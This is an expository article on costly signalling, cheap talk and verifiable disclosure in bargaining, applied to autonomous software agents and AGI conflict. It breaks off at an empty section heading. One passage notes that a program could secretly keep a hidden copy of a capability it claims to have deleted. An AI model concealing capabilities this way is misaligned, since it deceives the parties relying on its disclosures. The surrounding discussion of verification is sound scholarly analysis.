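# Costly signalling and mutual verification in bargaining between autonomous agents

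## Why rational agents fail to agree when each knows something the other does not

Costly signalling and mutual verification are two ways for bargaining parties to make their claims believable. A costly signal is an act that a dishonest party would lose too much by copying. In verification, one party lets the other check a claim, for instance by opening its records or, if it is software, its code. Both ideas come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists and political scientists worked out much of the theory between the 1970s and the 1990s with job applicants, firms and states in mind. Computer scientists have since extended it to autonomous agents, which are programs that pursue a goal on somebody's behalf and can negotiate, trade or compete without a person approving each step.

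Litigants go to trial and states go to war even though a settlement would have spared both sides the expense. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two people who must divide $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so a fight is worth $30 to each. Any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 is therefore better for both than fighting. If one side wins with probability p and the two sides' costs are c₁ and c₂, both prefer a settlement to a fight when that side's share is between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists whenever fighting costs something, the prize can be divided finely enough and neither side enjoys risk for its own sake. A high expected gain from victory therefore cannot by itself explain why anyone fights. Something must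 also stop the parties from finding a settlement inside the range or from keeping to it.

### A dispute with one unknown

Agents often fail to agree because one side does not know where the bargaining range lies. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows this with two countries on the verge of war over territory, an example adapted from *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011). The following version uses round numbers and two software agents.

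Agents A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A offers B a share, and B either accepts it or fights. The fight could be a lawsuit between the agents' owners, a price war or an attack on the other's systems, as long as the winner takes the whole prize and fighting has a cost for both agents, here 0.1 each. B wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Only B knows which it is. An agent's private information is what it knows about itself that matters to the bargain and that its rival does not know. Each possible version of that information is a type. A's prior belief, the probability it assigns to each type before either agent acts, is 0.6 for strong and 0.4 for weak, and B knows that A believes this.

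A strong B expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, and a weak B expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Neither accepts less than that, and we assume each accepts an offer of exactly that much. A then only needs to consider offering 0.2 or 0.6, because anything in between gives a weak B more than it needs and a strong B would still reject it.

| A's offer to B | If B is weak (0.4) | If B is strong (0.6) | A's expected payoff |
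|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | B accepts, A keeps 0.8 | B fights, A expects 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | B accepts, A keeps 0.4 | B accepts, A keeps 0.4 | 0.40 |

A offers 0.2, and a fight follows whenever B is strong, which happens with probability 0.6. Each fight reduces their combined payoff by 0.2, so the expected joint loss is 0.12.

These choices form a Bayesian equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each player, with an action for each of that player's types, such that no type expects to gain by acting differently given the prior and the other players' plans. Nobody has made a mistake, but the outcome is inefficient. An outcome is efficient when, given the true types, no feasible alternative makes one side better off without making another worse off. When B is strong, both sides would do better with a peaceful split of 0.35 to A and 0.65 to B than by fighting.

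A makes the generous offer that secures peace only if it is confident enough that B is strong. Slantchev and Tarar give the threshold as the difference between the two winning probabilities, divided by the sum of that difference and both sides' costs of fighting. Here the threshold is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 2/3, so A's belief of 0.6 falls just short. Higher costs would lower the threshold and make A more willing to offer generous terms. A wider gap between strong and weak would raise it, because the unnecessary concession to a weak opponent would be larger.

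Once B has turned down 0.2, A knows that B is strong and would like to offer 0.6. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, whom Slantchev and Tarar were answering, had objected in 2007 that models of this kind produce war only because the rules forbid A to revise its offer. But if A were known to improve its offer after a refusal, a weak B would also refuse the first offer and wait for 0.6, so A would learn nothing from a refusal. Slantchev and Tarar add that A could have guaranteed peace from the start by offering slightly more than 0.6, but it chooses to risk war by offering less.

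If A could see B's type, it would offer 0.6 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one, and nobody would fight. A would then expect 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is its original 0.44 plus the whole 0.12 that peace saves. A strong B gets 0.6 either way. The uninformed party therefore gets all the benefit of learning the truth, at least while it makes the only offer. An honest B has a positive reason to prove its strength only if doing so brings it part of the 0.12.

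### Why B's bare claim changes nothing

B cannot solve this problem by telling A its type. Such a statement is cheap talk, meaning that it costs nothing to make, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Suppose A believed the message "I am strong" and offered 0.6 in response. A weak B would send the same message to get 0.6 instead of 0.2. Since both types would send it, A would keep its prior of 0.6 and go back to offering 0.2.

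Fearon proved a more general version, in which B's cost of fighting can take many values and B can say anything beforehand. In every equilibrium where A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. Fearon suspected that the restriction to non-random demands was unnecessary but could not prove it. His historical example is Russia's warning to Germany on 21 July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to sound resolute whether it was or not. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had cabled that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

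Talk can still convey some information, however. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the founding paper on the subject, works out how much. In its best-known example, a sender knows a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and a receiver who does not know it must choose an action. The receiver wants the action to equal the number, while the sender wants it to be higher by a small bias b. The sender cannot credibly report the exact number, because it would always inflate it, but it can credibly make a coarser report. With b = 0.1, it can report whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like the action 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to prefer either report. As the bias grows, the reports get coarser, and once b reaches 1/4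 the sender cannot credibly convey anything. Cheap talk thus works to the extent that the two sides want the same thing. A and B have no such shared interest when B reports its own strength, since both types of B want the largest offer they can get.

Fearon noted two cases in which talk alone can be credible. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that cheap talk can credibly convey a willingness to negotiate seriously, which changes the terms. Parties that expect to meet again in similar circumstances may also protect a reputation for honesty. Neither case helps an agent that meets a stranger once and wants a bigger share. Such an agent needs evidence or a signal that a liar would be unwilling to send.

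### When no procedure can help

An arrangement is incentive compatible when no type gains by claiming to be another type. Giving B 0.6 if it says it is strong and 0.2 if it says it is weak would be efficient, but it is not incentive compatible because a weak B gains 0.4 by lying. Any peaceful arrangement that relies on B's word has to give both types the same share, and that share must be at least 0.6 because a strong B will not take less.

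A flat 0.6 for B would pass because it is efficient, gives B no reason to lie, and leaves A with 0.40, more than the 0.36 A would expect from fighting B whatever its type. A mediator with the power to impose this split could end the fights. The obstacle is that A is free to do slightly better for itself, at 0.44. One might hope that a better procedure could likewise fix every other bargaining failure.

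In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite consider a seller who owns an object and a buyer who might want it. Each privately knows what the object is worth to them. The two values are independent and their ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance whether a trade makes sense. A mechanism is any rule that turns the two sides' reports of their values into a price and a decision on whether to trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can simultaneously make truthful reporting optimal, leave both sides willing to take part whatever their values, run without outside money, and bring about a trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's.

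Suppose the buyer and seller each know only their own value for an item, and both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the buyer pays the value the seller reports, the buyer's own report affects whether the trade happens but not the price, so it has no reason to understate its value. Paying the seller the value the buyer reports keeps the seller honest in the same way. Every worthwhile trade then happens, but the seller receives more than the buyer pays, by an amount equal to the full gain from the trade. An outsider has to supply this difference, which averages 1/6 per meeting. Entry fees cannot recover the money, because a buyer with a value near 0 or a seller with a value near 1 expects to gain almost nothing and would not take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that when participation is voluntary, no pricing rule can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside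 subsidy.

Without a subsidy, the best mechanism for these uniform values allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. That forgoes 7 in every 16 worthwhile trades, but they are the ones with the smallest gains, so the average gain falls only from 32/192 to 27/192, about 84 per cent of what is possible. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had found an ordinary procedure with the same result, in which both sides submit a sealed price and trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. In its simplest equilibrium, a buyer with value 0.60 bids about 0.48 and a seller with value 0.45 asks 0.55. They do not trade, although they could have shared a gain of 0.15, because the buyer bids below his value and the seller asks for more than hers.

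The theorem applies only when nobody can check the bargainers' reports, and the rest of the subject builds on that limit. If a buyer could prove its value, a mechanism would no longer have to reward it for reporting that value honestly. DiGiovanni and Clifton use this to argue that, with verifiable disclosure and suitable commitments, agents can reach efficient outcomes that are not incentive compatible.

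### The causes of costly conflict

Private information is one of three explanations for war between rational states that Fearon considered sound. By itself it explains little, he argued, since both sides could share what they know and settle. The explanation also requires an incentive to misrepresent that information. States exaggerate their strength to extract concessions, and they hide it when showing it would make them easier to beat. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at even, while Russian leaders felt almost certain of winning. The Russians would have dismissed Japan's announcements, and the details that might have persuaded them were military secrets.

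Fearon's second explanation is that the parties cannot commit, meaning that they cannot bind their own later choices. A deal that both prefer can then collapse because one of them would later break it. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns doubted that he would stop there. More openness about military strength would not have helped, because the doubt concerned what the Soviet Union would do once it held the islands. The third explanation is that the prize cannot be divided. Fearon found this less convincing, since side payments, linked issues, lotteries or taking turns can usually divide almost anything.

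In 2022, Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni extended the list to artificial agents in a series of posts that opens with *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broadly human abilities or better. The second post, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, classifies every way they could find for agents that maximise expected utility to end up with an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative.

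| Cause | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Private information that an agent cannot or will not disclose | A offers 0.2 and B turns out to be strong |
| No credible commitment to a cooperative outcome | The Prisoner's Dilemma: each player gains by betraying the other, though both would prefer that neither did |
| An indivisible prize and no way to randomise | A holy site that neither side will share, with no lottery available |
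| A poor equilibrium where a better one exists | Two hunters each chase a hare because each expects the other to, though together they could catch a stag |
| Miscoordination | Two drivers head for each other, each expecting the other to swerve |
| Fear of a player that punishes cooperation | An agent refuses all cooperation in case its rival penalises those who offer it |

The first three rows build on Fearon's explanations and cover every reason that agents might have no efficient equilibrium: they have private information, they cannot make binding promises that depend on each other's promises, or they cannot use a shared random draw to settle what they cannot divide. The list is complete because, by an earlier theorem of Adam Kalai and colleagues, agents with none of these problems can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that beats what each could secure alone. The last three rows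 cover agents that have a good equilibrium available but miss it. The most important case is when each agent commits to a demand before it knows the other's and the demands turn out to be incompatible.

Clifton and his co-authors call their argument informal. They consider the last row implausible and include it only because rationality does not rule it out. The taxonomy also assumes that conflict is costly to the agents themselves. An agent that valued its rival's losses, or preferred punishing forever to accepting second best, might not prefer any settlement to a fight. Clifton and his co-authors think such extreme preferences are unlikely, but point out that milder versions shrink the bargaining range and so aggravate every other cause in the table.

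### What an agent may have to prove

Suppose that B is strong and wants A to know it. B must prove its type (here, its strength) in a way that a weak B could not imitate. The most direct way would be to grant A read access, which is permission to inspect an agent's code, weights (the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves) or logs without changing them. But an inspection may also reveal a weak point that A could attack, so B first needs assurance about what A will do afterwards. Only a commitment from A can provide that assurance, however strong or weak A is. A, in turn, needs to know that B's reports are truthful, meaning that nobody has edited the logs and that B actually runs the code it shows. These three problems are separate, and an agent may be able to solve one but not the others. For example, a state with excellent spies may know the exact size of its rival's army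 and still have no reason to trust the rival to keep a treaty.

Software agents differ from states and firms in ways that bear on all three. Their owners or rivals can copy, inspect, simulate and modify them. Clifton et al. describe a scheme in which two agents copy themselves, let the copies examine each other, and have the copies send back only what the bargain requires. Since a program's code determines what it does, a rival that reads an agent's code may learn about its future conduct as well as its present state, whereas a military inspection cannot show what a government will do later. An agent might also alter itself, or build a successor, so that it can no longer break a promise.

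In 2023 DiGiovanni and Clifton described the full combination of transparency and credible commitment as out of reach for the systems of the time and treated their results as an upper bound on cooperation. According to the taxonomy, trouble is most likely in an early period, when agents might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can make themselves transparent, or might fall behind a rival by spending time on doing so. There may also be a permanent limit, because some agents' willingness to fight may depend on so much detail that only a computationally demanding simulation would reveal it. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that failures of information are especially likely when the other party is human, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently.

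Goldstein's last point challenges an assumption behind every model above, that rational agents with the same information reach the same beliefs. Fearon followed the economist John Harsanyi in holding this view, which implies that any disagreement about who would win must come from something one side knows and the other does not. Fearon set aside disagreement that arises because the world is too complicated to analyse, classing it as a failure of full rationality. Two AI systems with different training could read the same logs and code, yet one could put B's chance of winning at 0.7 and the other at 0.4. In that case, disclosure would not narrow their disagreement.

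## Signals that are believed because lying would cost more

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how an act can prove something that words cannot. Employers in his model can see how much education applicants have, but not how able they are. To show that education could work purely as a signal, Spence assumed that it teaches nothing an employer can use.

His example has two groups of applicants. Members of group I produce 1 for an employer and members of group II produce 2. Getting an amount y of education costs y for members of group I and y/2 for members of group II, counting effort and time as well as fees. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least t of education and 1 to everyone else. Applicants then choose either 0 or t, since any other amount adds cost without adding pay. An applicant from group I who studies ends up with 2 − t, which is less than the 1 they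 would get without studying if t is more than 1. An applicant from group II who studies ends up with 2 − t/2, which is more than 1 if t is less than 2. If t is 1.5, only group II studies, and employers find that they are paying each worker what that worker produces.

This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types act differently, so their actions reveal their type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike and observers can't tell them apart. For example, if a quarter of applicants belong to group I and nobody studies, employers who compete for workers pay everyone the average product, 1.75.

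Separation works here because every extra unit of education costs group I more than it costs group II. Economists call this the single-crossing condition, because a curve through all the combinations of education and pay that a member of group I likes equally well crosses the equivalent curve for group II at most once. If education cost both groups the same, any threshold that attracted group II would also attract group I, because both gain 1 from the higher wage.

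### Choosing among many equilibria

Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives a separating equilibrium, and pooling at zero education is also an equilibrium if employers infer nothing from education. There are so many equilibria because employers never see certain amounts of education in equilibrium, so they can't learn from experience what those amounts imply about a worker.

In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion to narrow the set of equilibria. An observer who sees an unexpected act should rule out any type that would lose by it even with the best possible response, as long as some other type could gain. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and an applicant has an education level of 1.1. A member of group I could get at most 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, which is less than the 1 available without studying. The employer should conclude that the applicant is from group II and pay 2. But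 then members of group II have no reason to study up to 1.5. The same argument eliminates every threshold above 1, so only the cheapest separating equilibrium remains, in which group II spends 0.5 on education and keeps 1.5.

The criterion also eliminates pooling. When everyone gets 1.75 without studying, a member of group I who acquired 0.3 units of education could end up with at most 1.7, but a member of group II could end up with as much as 1.85, so employers should take the 0.3 units as proof of ability. Yet once the groups have separated, group I gets 1 and group II keeps 1.5, so a perfectly informative signal can leave both groups worse off than they were at 1.75. George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite objected in 1993 that this reasoning stops too early. If every member of group II acquired the 0.3 units, employers would infer that anyone without them belonged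 to group I and pay only 1, and then group I would want the 0.3 units too. The criterion is therefore a disputed guide to what rational agents would do.

### What would prove B's strength

In the dispute between A and B, A made a single offer, and a strong B got 0.6 whatever A believed, so B had no reason to send a costly signal. Suppose instead that the agents' owners agree beforehand to divide the prize according to A's estimate of each side's chance of winning. B then gets 0.7 if A believes it is strong and 0.3 otherwise. A strong B would turn down 0.3 and fight for an expected 0.6.

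| | Weak B | Strong B |
|---|---|---|
| A believes B is weak | 0.3 | 0.6, by fighting |
| A believes B is strong | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Most that B would pay to be believed | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A signal that costs both types the same cannot separate them. It would have to cost at least 0.4 to deter a weak B, but a strong B will pay at most 0.1. A would learn nothing from seeing B burn money in public, because a weak B gains more from being believed than a strong B does. A signal separates the types if it costs a strong B at most 0.1 and a weak B at least 0.4, so it must cost the weak type at least four times as much. Spence's applicants face an easier problem because they all gain equally from being believed. In Spence's example, it is enough that education costs able applicants half as much as it costs the others.

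Even the most wasteful signal that a strong B would be willing to send loses less on average than fighting. It wastes 0.1 when B is strong, which happens in 60 per cent of cases, so the expected loss is 0.06. The expected loss is 0.12 if A instead makes the single offer and a strong B fights.

### Who has to bear the cost

Biologists studying animal displays faced the same problem. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi argued that a peacock's tail is convincing because it makes survival harder and so demonstrates the bird's quality. He later extended this "handicap principle" to all signals and held that waste keeps them honest. Most biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which each extra unit of display harms a poor-quality male more than a good one. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right and that honest signalling requires waste.

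An honest signal does not have to cost its sender anything. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows this with a simple example. Suppose a signal costs nothing up to the sender's true quality and is lethal above it. Every animal then signals its true quality at no cost. The paper also proves that, under a smooth cost function, the honest sender's cost can be as close to zero as one likes, provided that the cost rises steeply enough just above the truth. Honesty depends on the cost of lying, which an observer may never see because nobody lies when the system works.

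Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, found that Grafen's equations constrain only the marginal cost, the extra cost of a slightly stronger display. The total cost in his model was positive because he separately assumed that the worst male's signal costs nothing. Penn and Számadó consider the model nearly identical to Spence's and think it does not support handicaps. The mathematical model in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* allows honest signals that are free or even beneficial to the sender.

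Lachmann and colleagues argue that some honest signals still take substantial resources to produce because the receiver cannot check them. A peahen cannot verify a male's genetic quality before she mates, so his tail has to take substantial resources to grow. A male sparrow's black bib advertises fighting ability and takes almost no resources to grow, but a rival who doubts it can start a fight, and other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. Similarly, in bargaining, if agent A can check agent B's claim later and punish a lie, an honest B need not waste resources to be believed.

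Penn and Számadó add that differences in benefits, not only in costs, can keep signals honest. They cite Magnus Enquist's 1985 model, in which weak and strong animals choose between two free signals before a contest. A weak animal that claims to be strong wins without a fight against weak rivals but risks a beating from strong ones, so it tells the truth if the risk outweighs the gain. In B's case the difference in benefits works against honesty, because a weak B gains more from being believed than a strong B does.

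### A bond that only liars lose

A contract can give B a cost function much like the one in Lachmann's example. B claims to be strong and deposits a bond with a third party, which audits the claim after the settlement. If the audit catches half of all lies, a weak B that lies gains 0.4 but loses half the bond on average, so a bond of 0.8 removes the profit from lying. A strong B pays nothing because it gets its deposit back.

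The bond has to equal the gain from lying divided by the chance of detection. If the audit caught only one lie in ten, B would have to deposit 4, four times the value of the whole prize, and B might not have that much.

A second limit applies when an audit sometimes condemns honest claimants. With a bond of 0.8, a strong B will accept a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 8, because above that its expected loss exceeds the 0.1 it gains from being believed. Raising the bond does not help, because it increases the expected losses of honest and dishonest claimants in the same proportion. The audit must therefore catch a lying B at least four times as often as it condemns an honest one. Lachmann and colleagues noticed the same difficulty among sparrows, where misreading an honest badge leads to a costly fight. They concluded that when receivers impose the penalties, natural selection should favour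 precise signals.

*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies promises of this kind in general. A sender who knows the facts advises a receiver who must act. Either can promise payments that depend on the receiver's action and on the facts, which somebody verifies afterwards. A shopkeeper might promise a refund if a product proves defective, or a customer might promise a technician a tip for a successful repair. Making a promise is free, and whoever makes it pays nothing later if the outcome that triggers payment never occurs.

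But the players choose these promises for their own benefit, and Geffner shows that the order in which they choose matters. If the sender commits first, the players' combined payoff is at least what the best fixed action would give them, but an efficient outcome may be impossible. If the receiver commits first, some equilibrium always achieves the highest possible combined payoff, but others may be worse than any equilibrium of the game without promises. If both commit at once, they can also end up with a lower combined payoff than in any equilibrium of that game.

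Geffner's players make their promises before the sender learns the facts, so the promise reveals nothing about them. B, however, already knows its type when it decides whether to post a bond, so A can take a refusal as a sign of weakness. The bond also works only if someone can establish the truth after a settlement. If A and B never fight, nobody sees who would have won, so the auditor needs evidence of B's strength that B could not have faked.

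### Sunk costs and tied hands

States in a crisis rarely have a neutral auditor. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two other ways leaders can make a threat credible. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, and the money is gone whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public threat, so that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them if they back down. This carries no penalty if the opponent gives way. In Fearon's model, leaders who send either kind of signal never back down when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war.

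The running example shows where the extra risk comes from. Sinking money would not help B, since a weak B would lose as much as a strong one. Suppose B instead pledges to fight unless it gets 0.7, and to forfeit more than 0.1 if it settles for less. Even a weak B that has made this pledge would rather fight for 0.2 than accept 0.3 and forfeit the penalty. If A always gave in, every weak B would make the pledge, because it would never have to honour it, so A must sometimes resist. If A resists four times in five, a weak B expects 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3 from the pledge, the same as it gets by admitting weakness. In equilibrium, every strong B and half of all weak Bs pledge, which makes A indifferent between giving in and resisting. Fights then happen with probability 0.64, compared with 0.6 without any signal, and a strong B gains only 0.02.

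Real signals often combine the two mechanisms. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation both sinks costs, because the state must pay for it whether or not war comes, and ties hands, because it makes victory more likely if war does come. In his model, unlike Fearon's, bluffing can occur in equilibrium.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. This adds two mechanisms to Fearon's.

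| Mechanism | When the sender pays | What the cost depends on | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | Nothing | Building a base abroad |
| Instalment costs | Later | Nothing | Running the base for years |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender recovers them by carrying out the threat | Moving civilians out of a likely war zone |
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it backs down | A public threat |

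A reducible cost is part of the cost of fighting that the sender pays in advance, which makes fighting later less costly. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Quek also points to a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, which reached Khrushchev shortly before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. Moves like these show a willingness to fight, but they would not prove that B can win. If B paid its lawyers in advance, it would spend at most 0.1, the full cost of fighting, and even a weak B would spend that to gain 0.4.

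Quek tested all four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war if Country Z did not withdraw from a disputed territory. Each participant saw one mechanism with a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. For sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands, a cost of 2 made the threat no more credible than a cost of 0, but a cost of 10 made it much more credible. Only reducible costs raised credibility both from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 10.

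These answers show how people judge a described threat when they have nothing at stake. In an earlier experiment, from 2016, Quek had participants play the game themselves. Senders were more likely to sink costs when randomly assigned high resolve, so the signal was informative, but receivers backed down equally often whether or not they saw it. By contrast, Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found in survey experiments published in 2018 that both sinking costs and tying hands increased credibility.

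People may also trust a costly signal that carries no information. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) had senders make promises that took different amounts of effort. Recipients trusted the more laborious promises more often, although the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked, recipients did not say that laborious promises were more reliable. The theory assumes that receivers work out which types would find a signal worth sending, and the evidence that people do this is mixed.

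### Waiting as a signal

Delay can also show how much a buyer values an item. In Anat Admati and Motty Perry's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1987), a buyer privately knows whether it values an item highly or only moderately, and each side may wait as long as it likes before answering an offer. A buyer that values the item only moderately can prove this by waiting, because a buyer that values it highly would lose more from each day without a deal.

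Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller and either 1 or 0.6 to the buyer, and that they would split the gain equally if the seller knew the buyer's value. The price would then be 0.5 for the eager buyer and 0.3 for the reluctant one. An eager buyer that posed as reluctant would gain 0.7 instead of 0.5, so the delay deters this only if it shrinks the value of a deal by at least two-sevenths. After the shortest such delay, the reluctant buyer still gains about 0.21, compared with 0.1 if it paid 0.5 at once, so only the reluctant buyer benefits from waiting. This works only if the seller cannot make a better offer in the meantime, which Admati and Perry's rules ensure.

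B could not prove its strength by delaying. A weak B would prefer 0.7 later to 0.3 now unless the delay shrank the prize to three-sevenths of its value. A strong B would then also receive only 0.3 after waiting, less than the 0.6 it can get by fighting immediately. Delay would prove strength only if it reduced a weak B's payoff by at least four times as much as a strong B's, perhaps because the weak B was running out of money.

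### How AI changes the price of a signal

Lachmann and colleagues predicted that signals backed only by their production cost would be unstable, because every sender benefits from a less costly way to produce them. Language models have provided one for written applications.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before such models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who did it were more likely to complete the job successfully. Once language models were widely used, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted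 whether a worker would complete the job.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined more than five million cover letters from the months before and after the platform introduced its own AI writing tool on 19 April 2023. Using the tool made letters 1.31 standard deviations more tailored, and the workers whose earlier letters had been least tailored improved most. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it.

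Galdin and Silbert simulated hiring in which employers learned nothing from written proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often, though the combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion after the tool's launch, but they call this result preliminary. Their data cover less than five months after it, and employers could still judge applicants by other signals.

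A signal can still work after it becomes cheaper. Suppose AI made education five times cheaper for everyone in Spence's example. Group II would have to acquire 5 units instead of 1 to stand out, but it would still spend 0.5. If AI helped group I more, so that each unit cost group I 0.20 and group II 0.15, group II would still need 5 units but would spend 0.75. The amount group II must spend depends on the ratio between the two groups' costs per unit. A signal can also fail because there is a limit on how much of it anyone can acquire. If that limit were 3 units, group I could acquire all 3 for 0.6 and gain 1. Cover letters may have failed for this reason too, because a letter can fit a job description only so closely.

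Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, analyses this problem when the AI provider chooses its technology and prices. Weaker senders save more effort per unit of AI output, so over some range a weaker sender with AI can improve its work more cheaply than a stronger one working by hand. Pooling, in which both types send the same signal, survives when a stronger sender would have to spend more to stand out than recognition is worth. Even when the types separate, the extra output can waste more than AI saves. Stronger senders can still distinguish themselves with evidence that AI does not easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. But requiring more of this evidence can reduce what the receiver learns, because the provider may respond by serving weaker customers in a pooling equilibrium instead of stronger ones in a separating equilibrium.

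In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) model workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. A separating equilibrium still exists, but purchases by less able workers raise the standard that abler ones must meet. Unless AI is very cheap, the ablest workers buy nothing and work harder than they would without AI. If workers can also sell their own output elsewhere and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work. Watermarking AI output would partly restore the link between effort and signal, but Cetemen and Ozdenoren note that attackers can remove watermarks and that the effect of watermarking on welfare is ambiguous.

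### What could cost a weak program more

Spending computation for its own sake is no better for B than burning money, because an operation costs a weak program as much as a strong one. Computation can reveal strength if A sets a new problem that a strong B solves far more efficiently than a weak B does. If the solution costs a strong B 0.05 and a weak B 0.5, the test separates the types unless a weak B can buy the answer from a better system for less than 0.4. A would have to supervise the test to prevent that.

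Escrow is easier to arrange between programs than between states because software can hold a deposit and release it automatically. The deposit must still be large enough to deter B from lying, given the chance that a lie is detected, and the escrow program needs a reliable report on whether B lied.

Giving up a capability is a better way to prove intentions than to prove strength. An agent that does not plan to attack loses little by deleting its attack tools, while one that does loses whatever it would have gained from the attack. The second loss can easily be more than four times the first. But disarming also lowers what B could expect from a fight, and therefore the share B can demand. A program can also keep a hidden copy of what it claims to have deleted, so A must be able to check that the capability is gone.

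A reputation works like a bond. If B would lose its good name when A discovered a lie, and A discovers half of all lies, that name must be worth at least 0.8 in future business to deter a weak B. An agent that can register a new identity for 0.1 and resume trading on equal terms has only 0.1 to lose. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). A community can make a name worth keeping by distrusting every newcomer until it has built up a record, but this also penalises honest newcomers because they might be old cheats under new names. Newcomers may face a similar disadvantage on Freelancer.com, where Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply rose by 22 per cent as cover letters lost their value.

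## Evidence that can be withheld but not faked

A weak B can send a costly signal if it is willing to give up enough, but there is some evidence it cannot produce however much it gives up. An audited account or a supervised test result can only show what is true, so its holder can choose whether to show it but cannot change its content. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. In the standard model, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced separately in 1981, a sender may prove any true statement about its type, however vague. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) defines a message as a set of types, and a sender can only send sets that contain its own type. A seller whose product has quality 3 can therefore prove "exactly 3" or "at least 2", or stay silent, but it cannot prove "at least 4".

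Evidence of this kind need not cost anything, because a weak B has no proof of strength to show. A costly signal, by contrast, had to cost a weak B four times as much as a strong one.

### Why every seller ends up disclosing

Suppose sellers have products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, in equal numbers. Each seller can prove its product's quality for free, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If no seller disclosed, buyers would pay the average, 3, and sellers of quality 4 and 5 would do better by proving their quality. The average among the silent sellers would then fall to 2, so sellers of quality 3 would disclose as well. That would lower the average to 1.5, and sellers of quality 2 would follow. Sellers of quality 1 gain nothing by disclosing, but buyers can infer their quality from their silence.

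Economists call this chain of inference unravelling. The sellers need not act in turn, because sellers and buyers can all work through the whole chain beforehand. Vague claims unravel in the same way. A buyer who sees proof of "at least 3" should conclude that the seller could not prove "at least 4", and pay 3.

Unlike Spence's applicants, the sellers spend nothing to set themselves apart. They receive an average of 3 whether all of them disclose or none do, so the good sellers' total gain from disclosure equals the bad sellers' total loss.

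### Proving B's strength

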